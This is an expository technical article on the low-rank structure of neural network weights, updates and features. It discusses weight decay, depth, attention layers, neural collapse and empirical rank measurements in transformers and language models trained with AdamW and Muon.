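W(t) = exp(−λt) W₀ − ∫₀ᵗ exp(−λ(t − s)) G(s) ds

The first term is what remains of the initial weights, and the second is the accumulated effect of the gradient. Decay shrinks both the initial weights and old gradient steps, but the gradient renews any component needed to fit the data, while the random initial weights are never renewed.

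In the earlier example, a layer of width 1,000 has initial singular values spread from 0 to 2 and an update with a spectral norm of about 0.03. If the gradient maintains a rank-one update of that size while decay shrinks everything else, then by λt = 3.5 the initial singular values have shrunk to at most 0.06, and the update is just large enough to produce a visible spike. By λt = 7, the stable rank of the whole matrix has fallen from 250 to about 2.

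That supposition is doubtful. By then, weight decay has changed the layer by about as much as its initial size and taken the network out of the kernel regime. The features and the NTK have changed too, so the initial kernel no longer determines which update the gradient would maintain.

For a realistic timescale, take one of the settings from Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, who trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with learning rate η = 0.005 and λ = 0.006. They write the penalty as λ‖W‖², without the half, so each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2ηλ = 0.99994. Shrinking the initial weights to a thousandth of their size takes

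ln(1,000) / 0.00006 ≈ 115,000 steps

With batches of 16 images, that is 37 passes through the 50,000 training images. Galanti and colleagues trained for 500 passes, dividing the learning rate by ten after 60, 100 and 200 passes. Over such a run, the initial weights shrink to about five millionths of their original size. Batches of 128 give only an eighth as many steps, so the initial weights shrink only to 22% of their original size.

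Leftover initial weights affect the result when two networks are added together. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) considered summing the weights of two networks trained on tasks whose inputs are nearly perpendicular. On an input from the first task, the second network disturbs the output through the slight overlap between the inputs and through its own initial weights. They proved for several simple architectures that the disturbance from the initial weights fades like exp(−λt) with weight decay, but would remain without it.

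If training runs until the weights stop changing, G + λW = 0, and therefore

W = −G/λ

The final weight matrix is then proportional to the gradient, so the reasons given earlier for the gradient's low stable rank also apply to the weights.

### Small batches

Galanti and colleagues derive a bound on the rank that does not require the weights to stop changing. Go back n steps from the end of training, at step T:

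W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} + (the last n gradient steps)

In a fully connected layer, a step on a batch of B examples adds rank at most B, one for each example, and the last n steps together have rank at most nB. Decay has shrunk everything older by the factor in front. Choosing n large enough to make the old part negligible shows that W_T, divided by its norm, lies within ε of a matrix of rank at most

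B log(2/ε) / (2ηλ)

For a convolutional layer, the bound is multiplied by the number of image patches the layer applies its filters to. The theorem requires that ηλ be below 1/2, that training run long enough, and that the ratio of the matrix's norms at successive steps tend to 1. It assumes nothing about the data or the initial weights, and the layer's width does not appear in the bound.

The bound is very loose, as Galanti and colleagues acknowledge. To show that it can be informative, they trained a network of width 10,000 with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. The bound is then about 7,100 for ε = 0.3, but about 11,200 for ε = 0.1, which is more than the width. In the ResNet setting above, with batches of 16, it would be about 800,000 for ε = 0.1 even in a fully connected layer. The derivation counts every example at every step as a new direction, although gradients overlap heavily.

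The 2022 experiments by Galanti and colleagues show the predicted trends. The number of singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without decay, batch size made little difference. However, the runs lasted a fixed number of passes through the data, so smaller batches also meant more steps, which erased more of the initial weights. In the worked example, 22% of the initial weights remains with batches of 128, and reducing the batch size to 16 removes it even without gradient noise.

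Disagreement between batches does matter in an argument from *Towards Better Generalization* (Chen, Yi and Yang, 2024). Suppose a two-layer ReLU network reaches weights where the gradient, including the weight-decay term, is zero on every possible batch of size B. Swapping one example in a batch for another leaves the gradient at zero, so all examples must have the same loss gradient. The first-layer matrix is a multiple of that gradient, which has rank one.

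This condition can almost never be met exactly. Each example's gradient is an outer product with that example's input, so the gradients can only match if all inputs lie on one line or the matrix is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore also allow batch gradients of norm up to ε, and prove that the matrix is then within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix. With B = 16 and λ = 0.0005, this bound is 64,000ε, so it is only informative when the batch gradients are very small.

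Noise has a clearer role in linear networks trained for matrix completion. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, cite a result that stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but not back. Because the network is a product of weight matrices, a direction with zero weight in every factor has zero gradient on every batch, so gradient noise can't make that weight nonzero.

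### Depth and the cost of rank

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which by itself has no preference for low rank. Depth changes that. Suppose a network computes A = W_L⋯W₁, a product of L weight matrices, and we want the factors with the smallest total squared Frobenius norm. For a single number σ = s₁s₂⋯s_L, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

s₁² + … + s_L² ≥ L (s₁²⋯s_L²)^(1/L) = Lσ^(2/L)

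with equality when every factor is σ^(1/L). For matrices, we can line up the singular vectors of neighbouring layers so that each singular value of A passes through its own separate channel. No other factorisation is cheaper, so the smallest cost is

cost(A) = L (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

With L = 1 this is the squared Frobenius norm, and with L = 2 it is twice the nuclear norm. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero σ, however small, and the cost divided by L approaches the rank. Compare a matrix that has singular values 1 and 1 with one that has 1.41 and 0:

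| Layers L | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (1.41, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.7 |

The two matrices have the same Frobenius norm, so weight decay on a single layer penalises them equally. With ten layers, the penalty for the rank-one matrix is about half that for the other.

The penalty applies to the product, and individual layers can look less low-rank than the product. If the product A has singular values 10 and 0.1, its stable rank is 1.0001. In the ten-layer factorisation of A with the smallest sum of squared weights, each layer has singular values 1.26 and 0.79 and a stable rank of 1.4.

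Some training without weight decay leads to the same penalty. The cross-entropy and logistic losses used for classification approach zero only as the weights grow to infinity, and the direction of the weights tends towards one that separates the classes by a given margin with small weights. As with weight decay, the penalty favours certain final solutions. In matrix completion, by contrast, the preference created by small initial weights comes from the path of training.

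### Products inside attention layers

Transformers contain products of two matrices with no nonlinear function between them. In an attention layer, the product of a "key" matrix and a "query" matrix determines how strongly one token (a piece of text or an image patch) draws on another, and a second such product passes the information on. By the formula for the weight-decay penalty, decay on the factors should act as a nuclear-norm penalty on each product.

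Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved this for any differentiable loss that depends on the factors A and B only through ABᵀ. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, the weights stop changing when

GB = −λA and GᵀA = −λB

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ gives AᵀGB = −λAᵀA. Transposing the second and multiplying by B gives AᵀGB = −λBᵀB. So AᵀA = BᵀB, which is the balanced arrangement, and the sum of squares equals twice the nuclear norm of the product. Every local minimum for the factors corresponds to a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices whose rank the factors allow.

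This also applies before training finishes. With infinitesimal steps, the difference AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks like exp(−2λt) throughout training, regardless of how the loss changes. The factors therefore become balanced on the same timescale on which weight decay erases their initial values.

In a two-layer linear network trained on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the nuclear norm penalty can lower the rank because it subtracts λ from each singular value of the target matrix, stopping at zero. If the target has singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the product of the two weight matrices has singular values 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so its rank is 3. A single matrix trained with the same weight decay keeps rank 5, because decay divides each singular value by 1.5, giving 0.67, 0.53, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.13.

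Large models usually train with AdamW, which applies decay separately from its adaptive steps, so the exact theorem does not cover them. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW's stationary points match those of a penalised loss with a different λ. They also found in 2024 that the nuclear norm and half the sum of squares almost coincide in the attention layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. The pressure towards low rank can still be weak. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that default decay leaves the attention matrices of a one-billion-parameter model near full rank.

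### Nonlinear networks

The cost formula applies to a product of matrices, and a network with a ReLU between its layers doesn't reduce to one. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, showed how much this can matter using a network with two hidden neurons and two training examples. The inputs are unit vectors at an angle between 90° and 180°, and the targets are two independent unit vectors. A rank-one first-layer matrix can fit such data if the two neurons' weight vectors point in opposite directions and each neuron responds to a different input.

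Gradient descent does not find that solution. Timor and colleagues proved that if gradient descent starts close enough to zero and reaches zero loss, the first layer has rank 2. A neuron that responds to only one input moves only along that input, so the two neurons end up pointing roughly along the two inputs. Because those inputs are not opposite, the neurons do not lie on a single line, as rank 1 would require. In 2022 they ran the experiment 288 times with nearly perpendicular inputs. Loss became negligible in 79 runs, and none of those came close to rank 1, even by stable rank.

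The result rules out a general tendency towards the lowest possible rank, but not a tendency towards low rank in a wide layer. With two training examples, the first layer's update has rank at most two, however wide the layer is.

With enough depth, the preference for low rank returns. Suppose some network of k layers, each with Frobenius norm at most B, fits the data. Timor and colleagues then consider the network of k′ layers that fits the same data with the smallest sum of squared weights. In each layer, take the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, which is the square root of the stable rank. For non-negative targets, with a mild condition on their scale, the harmonic mean of this ratio over the layers is at most

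B^(k/k′)

If k = 3 and B = 4, the bound is 2 for six layers and 1.15 for thirty, corresponding to stable ranks of 4 and 1.3. For two-class classification, the bound approaches √2, a stable rank of 2, because a ReLU network needs two neurons to pass on a number that can be positive or negative.

The proof compares the smallest-norm network with one that computes the output in its first k layers and then passes it through a single neuron in each remaining layer. The average rank across layers can therefore be low when most layers only pass the output on, and the theorem does not show that the layers computing it have low rank. It also assumes that training finds the smallest-norm fit.

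Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori drop that last assumption and allow any point at which training with decay comes to rest, provided the activation function is smooth and, like ReLU, scales with its input. (They define stable rank without squaring, so the figures here are converted.) For a network of K layers with final training loss ℓ, the same harmonic mean is at most

√(ℓ^(1/2 − 1/K) / λ)

This result requires strong weight decay but little depth. With three layers, a loss of 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the bound allows a typical stable rank of about 930. The experiments are more favourable than the theorem, since stronger decay lowered the average stable rank even in networks with few layers and many classification errors.

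#### Rank of a nonlinear function

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, asks instead what very deep networks with decay prefer as functions. Jacot, one of the three researchers who introduced the NTK, contrasts this preference with the kernel regime, which lacks such sparsity. Two definitions of rank replace the usual one:

- The *Jacobian rank* is the highest rank, over all inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs (not the weights, as in the NTK's Jacobian).
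- The *bottleneck rank* is the smallest k for which the function can first compress its input to k numbers and then calculate the output from those numbers alone.

For ReLU-like networks that are wide enough, the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a function, divided by the depth L, approaches a value between these two ranks as L grows. The upper bound comes from a network whose first few layers compress the input to k numbers, whose last few layers calculate the output, and whose layers in between copy the k numbers unchanged. Each copying layer adds k to the sum of squared weights, so these layers account for most of the sum in a very deep network.

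Very deep networks can take this too far. A function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set, by projecting the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide and then bending the output to pass through every target. Its cost is about L + C_N, where C_N depends on the N training examples. A true function of rank k costs about kL + C, and C does not grow with N. The rank-one fit becomes cheaper roughly when

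(k − 1)L > C_N − C

Since C_N grows without limit as examples are added, Jacot argues that there is a range of depths at which the network recovers the true rank. Deeper networks underestimate it. In linear matrix completion, by contrast, the lowest-rank solution is almost always the one we want.

#### Linear layers at the end of a nonlinear network

Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, obtained low-rank weight matrices without decay, for networks that end in several linear layers. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, two neighbouring linear layers keep the difference

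W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_l W_lᵀ

at its initial value. In classification into two classes the network has one output, so the last matrix is a single row and has rank one. If the weights grow without limit, the fixed difference becomes negligible in comparison. The second-to-last matrix must then approach rank one too, and so must the linear layers before it. Here growth does the work of decay, by making the initial weights relatively small.

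The theorem requires the norms of these layers to diverge and the signs of the weights to stop changing. In a ReLU layer, the argument covers only the neurons that stay active, or stay inactive, on all training examples. Le and Jegelka show that the layer's full weight matrix need not satisfy the same relation.

#### Depth before training

Part of the effect of depth is present before training. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, drew 4,096 random networks at each of several depths from 1 to 16 and passed 256 random inputs through every network. They measured the effective rank of the features' Gram matrix but reported its logarithm, the entropy, so a value of 2 means an effective rank of 7.4. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks, with or without ReLU.

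In a linear network, each additional random matrix spreads the singular values of the product further apart, which lowers the product's effective rank even though every weight matrix has full rank. This effect is present at initialisation, and features stay fixed in the kernel regime, so they keep whatever low effective rank depth gave them. This is one of the few kinds of low rank that a very wide lazy network and a feature-learning network can both have, and it is a property of the features, not the weights.

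Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks still had features of lower effective rank after training to zero error. In linear networks, the pattern held under several optimisers, including random search. They conjecture that low-rank functions occupy a larger share of weight space in deeper networks. They also found that very deep ReLU networks fail to fit high-rank linear functions that shallow ones fit perfectly, and note that either poor optimisation or a preference for low rank could explain this failure.

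### Neural collapse or still lower rank

For classifiers, theorists disagree about which low-rank structure training should produce. Papyan, Han and Donoho described one candidate, *neural collapse*, in 2020. Late in training, the last-layer features of all examples in a class converge to their class mean. Once the overall average is subtracted, the K class means are equally long and equally far apart, which requires K − 1 dimensions. Later researchers found similar patterns, called deep neural collapse, in earlier layers.

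Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* that collapse by itself gives low-rank weights. At a stationary point of training with weight decay, a weight matrix is a sum of outer products, one per example. If all examples in each of the K classes have the same features and label, only K of these outer products are distinct, so the matrix has rank at most K. When collapse is incomplete, the matrix's distance from a rank-K matrix is at most a constant times the spread within classes, divided by the weight decay coefficient λ. Weaker decay therefore requires tighter collapse for the same guarantee. In the kernel regime the hidden features barely move, so the spread within classes stays close to its initial value.

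The dispute is about whether the rank should be K or less. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, studied the last L layers of a ReLU network under squared loss and weight decay. They treated the features entering those layers as free variables, assuming the rest of the network can produce any features. In their set-up, which has no biases, deep neural collapse puts the class means in K perpendicular directions. They proved that this is not the best solution if L is at least 3 and K at least 10, or if L is at least 4 and K at least 6.

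Their better solution represents each class by a pair of active neurons. Five neurons form ten possible pairs, enough for ten classes, so the middle layers need rank 5 rather than 10. In general, for K classes, the rank grows like √K. The final ReLU then raises the rank to K, which is necessary for the output to separate the classes perfectly. The best solution keeps one part of neural collapse, in that all examples of a class still share the same last-layer features.

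Garrod and Keating extended the result to cross-entropy loss, using linear layers on top of free features. The cost formula shows why depth decides the matter. Suppose there are ten classes with one example each, and the score of the correct class must exceed every other score by at least 1. Three possible 10 × 10 score matrices are:

- Collapse, which has nine singular values of 1.
- Pairs, in which each class has one opposite, with five singular values of 2.
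- A circle, with the classes at the corners of a regular decagon, which has two singular values of 26.2.

Counting the free features as one matrix in the product, their costs are:

| Matrices in the product | Collapse (rank 9) | Pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 104.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 57.4 | 38.4 |

With two matrices, the case that most of the early theory covered, collapse has the smallest weight-decay penalty of the three. With three matrices, the pairs can have a smaller penalty. Garrod and Keating prove that collapse cannot be the global optimum with three matrices and at least six classes, or with four or more matrices and at least four classes. For very deep products with weak enough weight decay, they prove that at most two singular values of the normalised scores remain non-negligible.

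Real networks nonetheless often collapse. In the 2024 experiments of Súkeník and colleagues, collapse was common with weak decay, low learning rates and wide layers, while strong decay, high learning rates and narrow layers led to very low rank. Garrod and Keating offer two reasons for the collapse. When decay is weak, there are collapsed solutions from which no small change lowers the loss to second order, so gradient descent can settle there. And as the network gets wider, the dimension of the set of weights that produce collapse grows faster than the dimensions of the sets that produce lower-rank solutions. The second reason is a heuristic, because training does not necessarily reach a larger set more often.

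Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, have since trained the same kind of linear model with cross-entropy alone and shown that training does not need weight decay to favour the lower-rank solutions. Low-rank matrices lose less of their norm when multiplied together. If five matrices each have Frobenius norm 1 and nine equal singular values, and their singular vectors line up, the product has norm 1/81, compared with 1/4 if each matrix has two equal singular values. Once every example is classified correctly, larger scores mean a lower cross-entropy loss, so the rank-two network reaches a lower loss with weights of the same norm.

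In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry assumptions, the best arrangement places the classes evenly around a circle. This is a softmax code, the arrangement that best separates the classes when the features have too few dimensions for neural collapse. Here the features have enough dimensions, but depth alone makes the network use only two of them. The circle increases the network's confidence but puts neighbouring classes close together, only 36° apart with ten classes.

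Depth also changes the path of training. Near zero, larger singular values grow faster, which makes collapse unstable, and adding layers expands the unstable region. Large width has the opposite effect, as it does in matrix completion, because wide random initial weights push early training towards collapse.

For a ten-class problem and a layer of width 1,000, the disagreement is between rank 2 and rank 10, both of which are very low. It matters more when there are many classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, usually more than its features have dimensions, so full neural collapse is geometrically impossible and a bound of K on the rank has no effect.

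## The ranks measured in trained networks

The rank of a language model's weights therefore has to be measured. Two papers that define rank differently can describe similar matrices as nearly full-rank and as low-rank without contradicting each other.

### Final weights

The most direct measurements on a modern language model come from *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, by Han, Bordt and colleagues. In 2026 they pretrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, at eleven weight decay settings from 0 to 1.0. They measured the "pseudo-rank" of two matrix products in the attention layers, query-key and value-projection. Pseudo-rank is the share of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. With the default decay of 0.1, both products stayed nearly full-rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the pseudo-rank of the query-key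 product but left the value-projection product close to full rank.

The model has a width of 2,048 and 16 attention heads, so its architecture limits the rank of each head's query-key product, a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, to 128. "Nearly full-rank" presumably means close to that limit. The pseudo-rank also gives small singular values a lot of weight. The earlier matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of size 1 has a pseudo-rank of 95%, although its stable rank is 2. These attention matrices could therefore have a few dominant directions that the pseudo-rank doesn't reveal.

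Part of the result follows from how much of the random initial weights remained after each run. AdamW multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ at every step. Given the published batch size, a run took about 14,300 steps. With the published learning rates, ηλ adds up over those steps to about 0.31 at the default decay and 3.1 at a decay of 1.0. The last row below is for the fully trained OLMo-2-1B, which used 144 times as much data. Its entry for the initial weights assumes the same batch size and learning rates.

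| Training | Weight decay | Initial weights left | Query-key product | Value-projection product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,300 steps | 0.1 | about 73% | nearly full rank | nearly full rank |
| 14,300 steps | 1.0 | about 4% | about half | nearly full rank |
| 144 times as much data | 0.1 | practically none | nearly full rank | nearly full rank |

The first row fits the kernel account, in which the initial weights survive and keep the final matrix full-rank. But it also fits feature learning, because any network would keep most of its initial weights over such a short run with so little decay. The last row contradicts the kernel account. The initial weights are gone, so training must have filled nearly all the available directions. The same is probably true of the value-projection product at a decay of 1.0.

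Longer training does not always lower the rank, either. A run on seven times as much data as the short ones, with the default weight decay, ended with a lower rank than both the short run and the fully trained model. Han and colleagues suspect that the run's different learning-rate schedule was the cause. In their Llama-2 models, the value-projection rank hardly changed up to a weight decay of 1.0, but above that it collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

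Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values of a matrix by the same factor, so it lowers the effective rank only indirectly. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) instead subtract the same amount from every singular value, which approximates a nuclear-norm penalty.

In a LLaMA-type language model with 257 million weights, this change lowered the mean effective rank, by Roy and Vetterli's definition, by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay. The validation loss rose by 1.10%. Effective rank also fell in models with 124 to 500 million weights, although it barely changed in the token embeddings and the output layer. Applying the penalty only in a short fine-tuning stage after ordinary pretraining worked much worse. It needed a far larger coefficient and raised the loss more for the same rank.

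Andriianov and colleagues chose effective rank over stable rank because it predicts how far they can truncate a matrix. Model quality held up when they truncated matrices to their effective rank, but fell sharply below that. These experiments show that a language model can work with weights of much lower rank than usual. They provide little evidence about the kernel account, since the low rank comes from the added penalty.

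#### Adam and Muon

The choice of optimiser also changes the rank of the weights. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, takes the running average of the gradient and sets all its singular values to roughly one before updating the weights. If the average has two strong directions and many weak ones, the update moves the weights about equally far along all of them.

Muon usually produces weights with more even singular values than Adam does. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports this for transformers, using effective rank among other measures and averaging over ten random seeds. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) finds regularised singular values in the query, key and value matrices of a LLaMA model with 0.5 billion weights under Muon, but not under AdamW. In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*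 (2026), three networks for classifying 3D shapes also had higher stable and effective ranks under Muon than under Adam in most layers.

AdamW's effect on rank is less uniform. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a small language model trained on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. In a small vision transformer with a matching architecture and training budget, AdamW did not collapse the rank and outperformed Muon.

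These differences contradict the kernel account for the networks concerned. In the kernel regime, training changes the weights so little that each matrix nearly keeps its initial spectrum, whichever optimiser is used. If two optimisers produce clearly different spectra from the same kind of initialisation, the weights must have moved a long way in at least one run.

### Weight updates

Balzano and colleagues reproduce measurements on four networks from *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (Kwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Kwon and colleagues trained the linear network and the multilayer network on MNIST, and VGG and ViT-B on CIFAR-10. As evidence, they plot the singular values of the update over time, but they don't set a threshold for large values or count how many there are.

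Both data sets have ten classes, and the measurements come from the next-to-last layer, which explains much of the result. In a linear network, the backward signal at that layer is a combination of the ten rows of the last weight matrix, so every gradient has rank at most ten. If the last matrix stays fixed, as in the kernel regime, the whole update also has rank at most ten. Nonlinear functions weaken this limit but don't remove it entirely. Balzano and colleagues note that low-rank structure tends to be stronger in deeper layers, as this explanation would suggest. The measurement fits the kernel account, but a network that learns features and has ten outputs should give a similar result.

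#### A subspace of twice the number of outputs

In 2026, Xu, Yaras and colleagues proved the observation in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* for a two-layer network with d input coordinates and K outputs, where K is less than d/2. The first-layer matrix starts as a matrix with perpendicular unit columns, multiplied by a small number ε. The second layer W₂ stays fixed, and the activation function is smooth and zero at zero. The input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the loss is the squared error.

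With tiny weights, every neuron operates close to zero, where a smooth function is almost a straight line. The first gradient is then approximately a multiple of

W₂ᵀYXᵀ

where X and Y hold the inputs and targets as columns. This matrix has rank at most K because W₂ has only K rows. A step along it reads K input directions and writes to K directions among the hidden neurons. The initial matrix already connects those K hidden directions to input directions of its own, generally different ones. Together the two sets make 2K input directions. On the remaining p = d − 2K, the matrix goes on acting roughly as it did at the start.

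The theorem bounds how fast the rest of the matrix can change. In suitable fixed coordinates, which depend only on the initial weights and the first gradient, each block outside the main one changes in a single step by at most a constant times

η √p · √(σ₁²A²/p + σ²_{K+1})

Here σ₁ and σ_{K+1} are singular values of the current gradient, and A measures how far its K leading directions have turned since the start. The update therefore stays low-dimensional if the gradient stays close to rank K and its leading directions turn little. Xu and colleagues do not prove that this happens, but they measured the gradient's behaviour in their own setting, took that behaviour as an extra assumption and derived a more explicit bound from it.

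The smoothness of the activation function affected how fast the weights changed in six networks trained on synthetic data with 32 inputs and 4 classes. In each network, 24 directions should hardly have moved. They changed slowly with ELU, GELU and SiLU, which the study classes as smooth, and noticeably faster with ReLU and two of its variants. ReLU has its kink exactly at zero, so however small the weights are, some neurons are on and others off for any given input. The gradient therefore has more than K substantial directions from the first step.

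In four-layer networks with smooth activations, the predicted subspace still contained almost all of the squared change in each hidden layer. It contained most of the change when the networks were trained with cross-entropy loss on correlated inputs, although the share was lower with Adam and Muon than with gradient descent.

A stricter test confines the network to the predicted subspace. Xu and colleagues did this on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, for which K = 10 and d = 784. They replaced the 784 × 784 hidden layers with 20 × 20 ones between two thin matrices, which cut the number of weights from about 1.85 million to 40,000. The small network matched the full one's test loss and accuracy almost exactly when it started in the predicted subspace, but got stuck at a much worse solution when it started in a random subspace of the same size.

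They repeated this with the three-layer classifier at the end of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, estimating the subspace from a single batch of 128 images:

| What they trained | Start in the predicted subspace | Start in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | close to the full classifier | no better than guessing |
| Classifier only, on frozen features | about 5–10% less accurate than the full classifier | no better than guessing |

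Doubling the subspace to 4K dimensions noticeably narrowed the gap in the second row. This may be because 20 directions are enough when the earlier layers can adapt their features to them, but not always when the features are fixed. If so, feature learning was partly responsible for the low rank in the whole-network run.

The theorem alone does not distinguish the kernel account from feature learning. The kernel regime predicts that the gradient keeps its initial directions, whereas starting from tiny weights is the usual way to leave that regime. The bound covers both cases because it allows the gradient's directions to change and becomes looser the more they do.

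#### Gradual rank increase in transformers

Attention layers start from larger random weights, and their updates are also low-rank. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. They tracked the stable rank of the change in each head's query-key and value-output products. It rose gradually during training, less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and remained low compared with the initial spectrum.

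They proved a simplified version for transformers whose attention matrices are diagonal and start near zero. Training then follows the same greedy procedure as in matrix completion, even though attention is nonlinear. Each stage raises the rank by at most one and takes time proportional to log(1/α), where α is the size of the initial weights.

A gradual rise by itself is consistent with the kernel account, because gradient descent with a fixed kernel also learns strong directions before weak ones. The effect of initialisation scale is harder for that account to explain. Boix-Adserà and colleagues scaled the initial weights of all layers together in a six-layer vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and smaller initial weights led to weight changes of lower stable rank. Shrinking the initial weights moves a network away from the kernel regime, so the trend suggests feature learning. The changes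 were still low-rank at the default scale, where the theorem does not apply.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) has since reported that rank grows slowly in matrices initialised at exactly zero, where the final matrix equals the total update. Under AdamW, the rank of the zero-initialised output projections was still rising at the end of the run, so the final rank of such a matrix depends partly on when training stopped. Over the first hundred steps, AdamW's gradients also had the lowest effective rank of the optimisers compared. Either regime could produce this slow growth in rank.

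### Hidden features

Yu and Wu (2023) concluded in *Compressing Transformers* that transformers have low-rank features but not low-rank weights. These findings are compatible because a full-rank layer can produce low-rank outputs from low-rank inputs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out that full-rank weights are also consistent with the low-rank updates in their own work.

The compression method uses principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean of the outputs and then finds the directions along which they vary most. The low rank therefore does not come only from the common mean that dominates ReLU activations and the NTK. Using only 2,000 unlabelled images, Yu and Wu removed 33% of the weights of the vision transformer DeiT-B and lost 0.23% accuracy on ImageNet.

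That figure also indicates how loosely "low-rank" applies here. Two factors of rank r that replace a 768 × 768 matrix together have 1,536r entries. If the method removed the same share from every layer, it would keep about 257 directions in matrices of that size and about 410 in the larger feedforward matrices. Such a result does not show that ten or twenty directions are enough.

*Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports high-rank weights and low-rank features in large language models too, and finds that some types of layer tolerate compression much better than others. By contrast, *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) describes embedded text and images as high-rank and only embedded time series as low-rank. It also finds that the numerical rank, the number of singular values above a chosen cut-off, increases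 from layer to layer.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Embeddings are the input to the first layer, whereas Yu and Wu compressed the outputs of layers throughout the network. A rank measured with a cut-off also includes many weak directions that contribute little to the variance.

Low-rank features in a trained transformer are equally consistent with the kernel account and with feature learning. Even features that stay fixed throughout training, as the kernel account assumes, can inherit a low rank from the data. Telling the two accounts apart requires tracking the features during training.

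Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, measured rank in 4,084 small networks trained on synthetic data, with 32 training examples and 64 inputs and outputs. At intervals they recorded the lowest stable rank of any layer's activations. The last column gives the share of runs that reached a training loss below 0.001.

| Path of the stable rank | Share of runs | Mean stable rank | Successful runs |
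|---|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.5 | 42.8% | 7.8 | 35.1% |
| Fell to 1.5 or less, then recovered | 4.6% | 2.8 | 82.9% |
| Low, with little or no recovery | 25.6% | 1.2 | 41.0% |
| Stuck at a single direction | 27.1% | 1.0 | 0.9% |

Gowda and Mittal call the first path "persistent high rank", but a layer with a stable rank of only 2 would qualify. The recoveries contradict the kernel account, in which features barely change, but they make up fewer than one run in twenty. The other paths are compatible with either regime.

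Most of the networks stuck at a single direction were already there at the first recorded epoch. This happened more often in deeper networks and less often in those with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. It resembles the low effective rank that Huh and colleagues found in deep random networks before training, but in these runs it accompanied a failure to learn rather than a simple solution. The same paths appeared in four types of network trained on CIFAR-10, though their connection with success depended on the configuration.

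Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, can also lower the rank of features. Balzano and colleagues trained three networks, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a dropout rate of 60%, and the last layer's activations gradually became low-rank. This gradual change is feature learning, which the fixed-kernel calculation leaves out.

### The path of training

Other measurements concern the path training takes through the space of all weights. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) compared the gradient with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all pairs of weights. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Soon after training began, the gradient lay almost entirely in the subspace spanned by the top *k* eigenvectors, where *k* is the number of classes.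 That subspace changed only slowly, so learning seemed to take place within about ten dimensions out of possibly millions.

Under the kernel account, the gradient in full-batch training should leave the top subspace once the network has fitted the strong directions. With squared loss, the Hessian of the linearised model is JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Θ = JJᵀ. The gradient's component along each eigenvector is √λ times the error left in that direction. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, the components start at 10, 1 and 0.1, so the gradient points almost entirely along the steepest direction. After 5,000 steps they are practically 0, 0.007 and 0.095, and nearly all of the gradient lies in the weakest direction. The 2018 observation that the gradient stays in the top subspace contradicts this simple version of the account.

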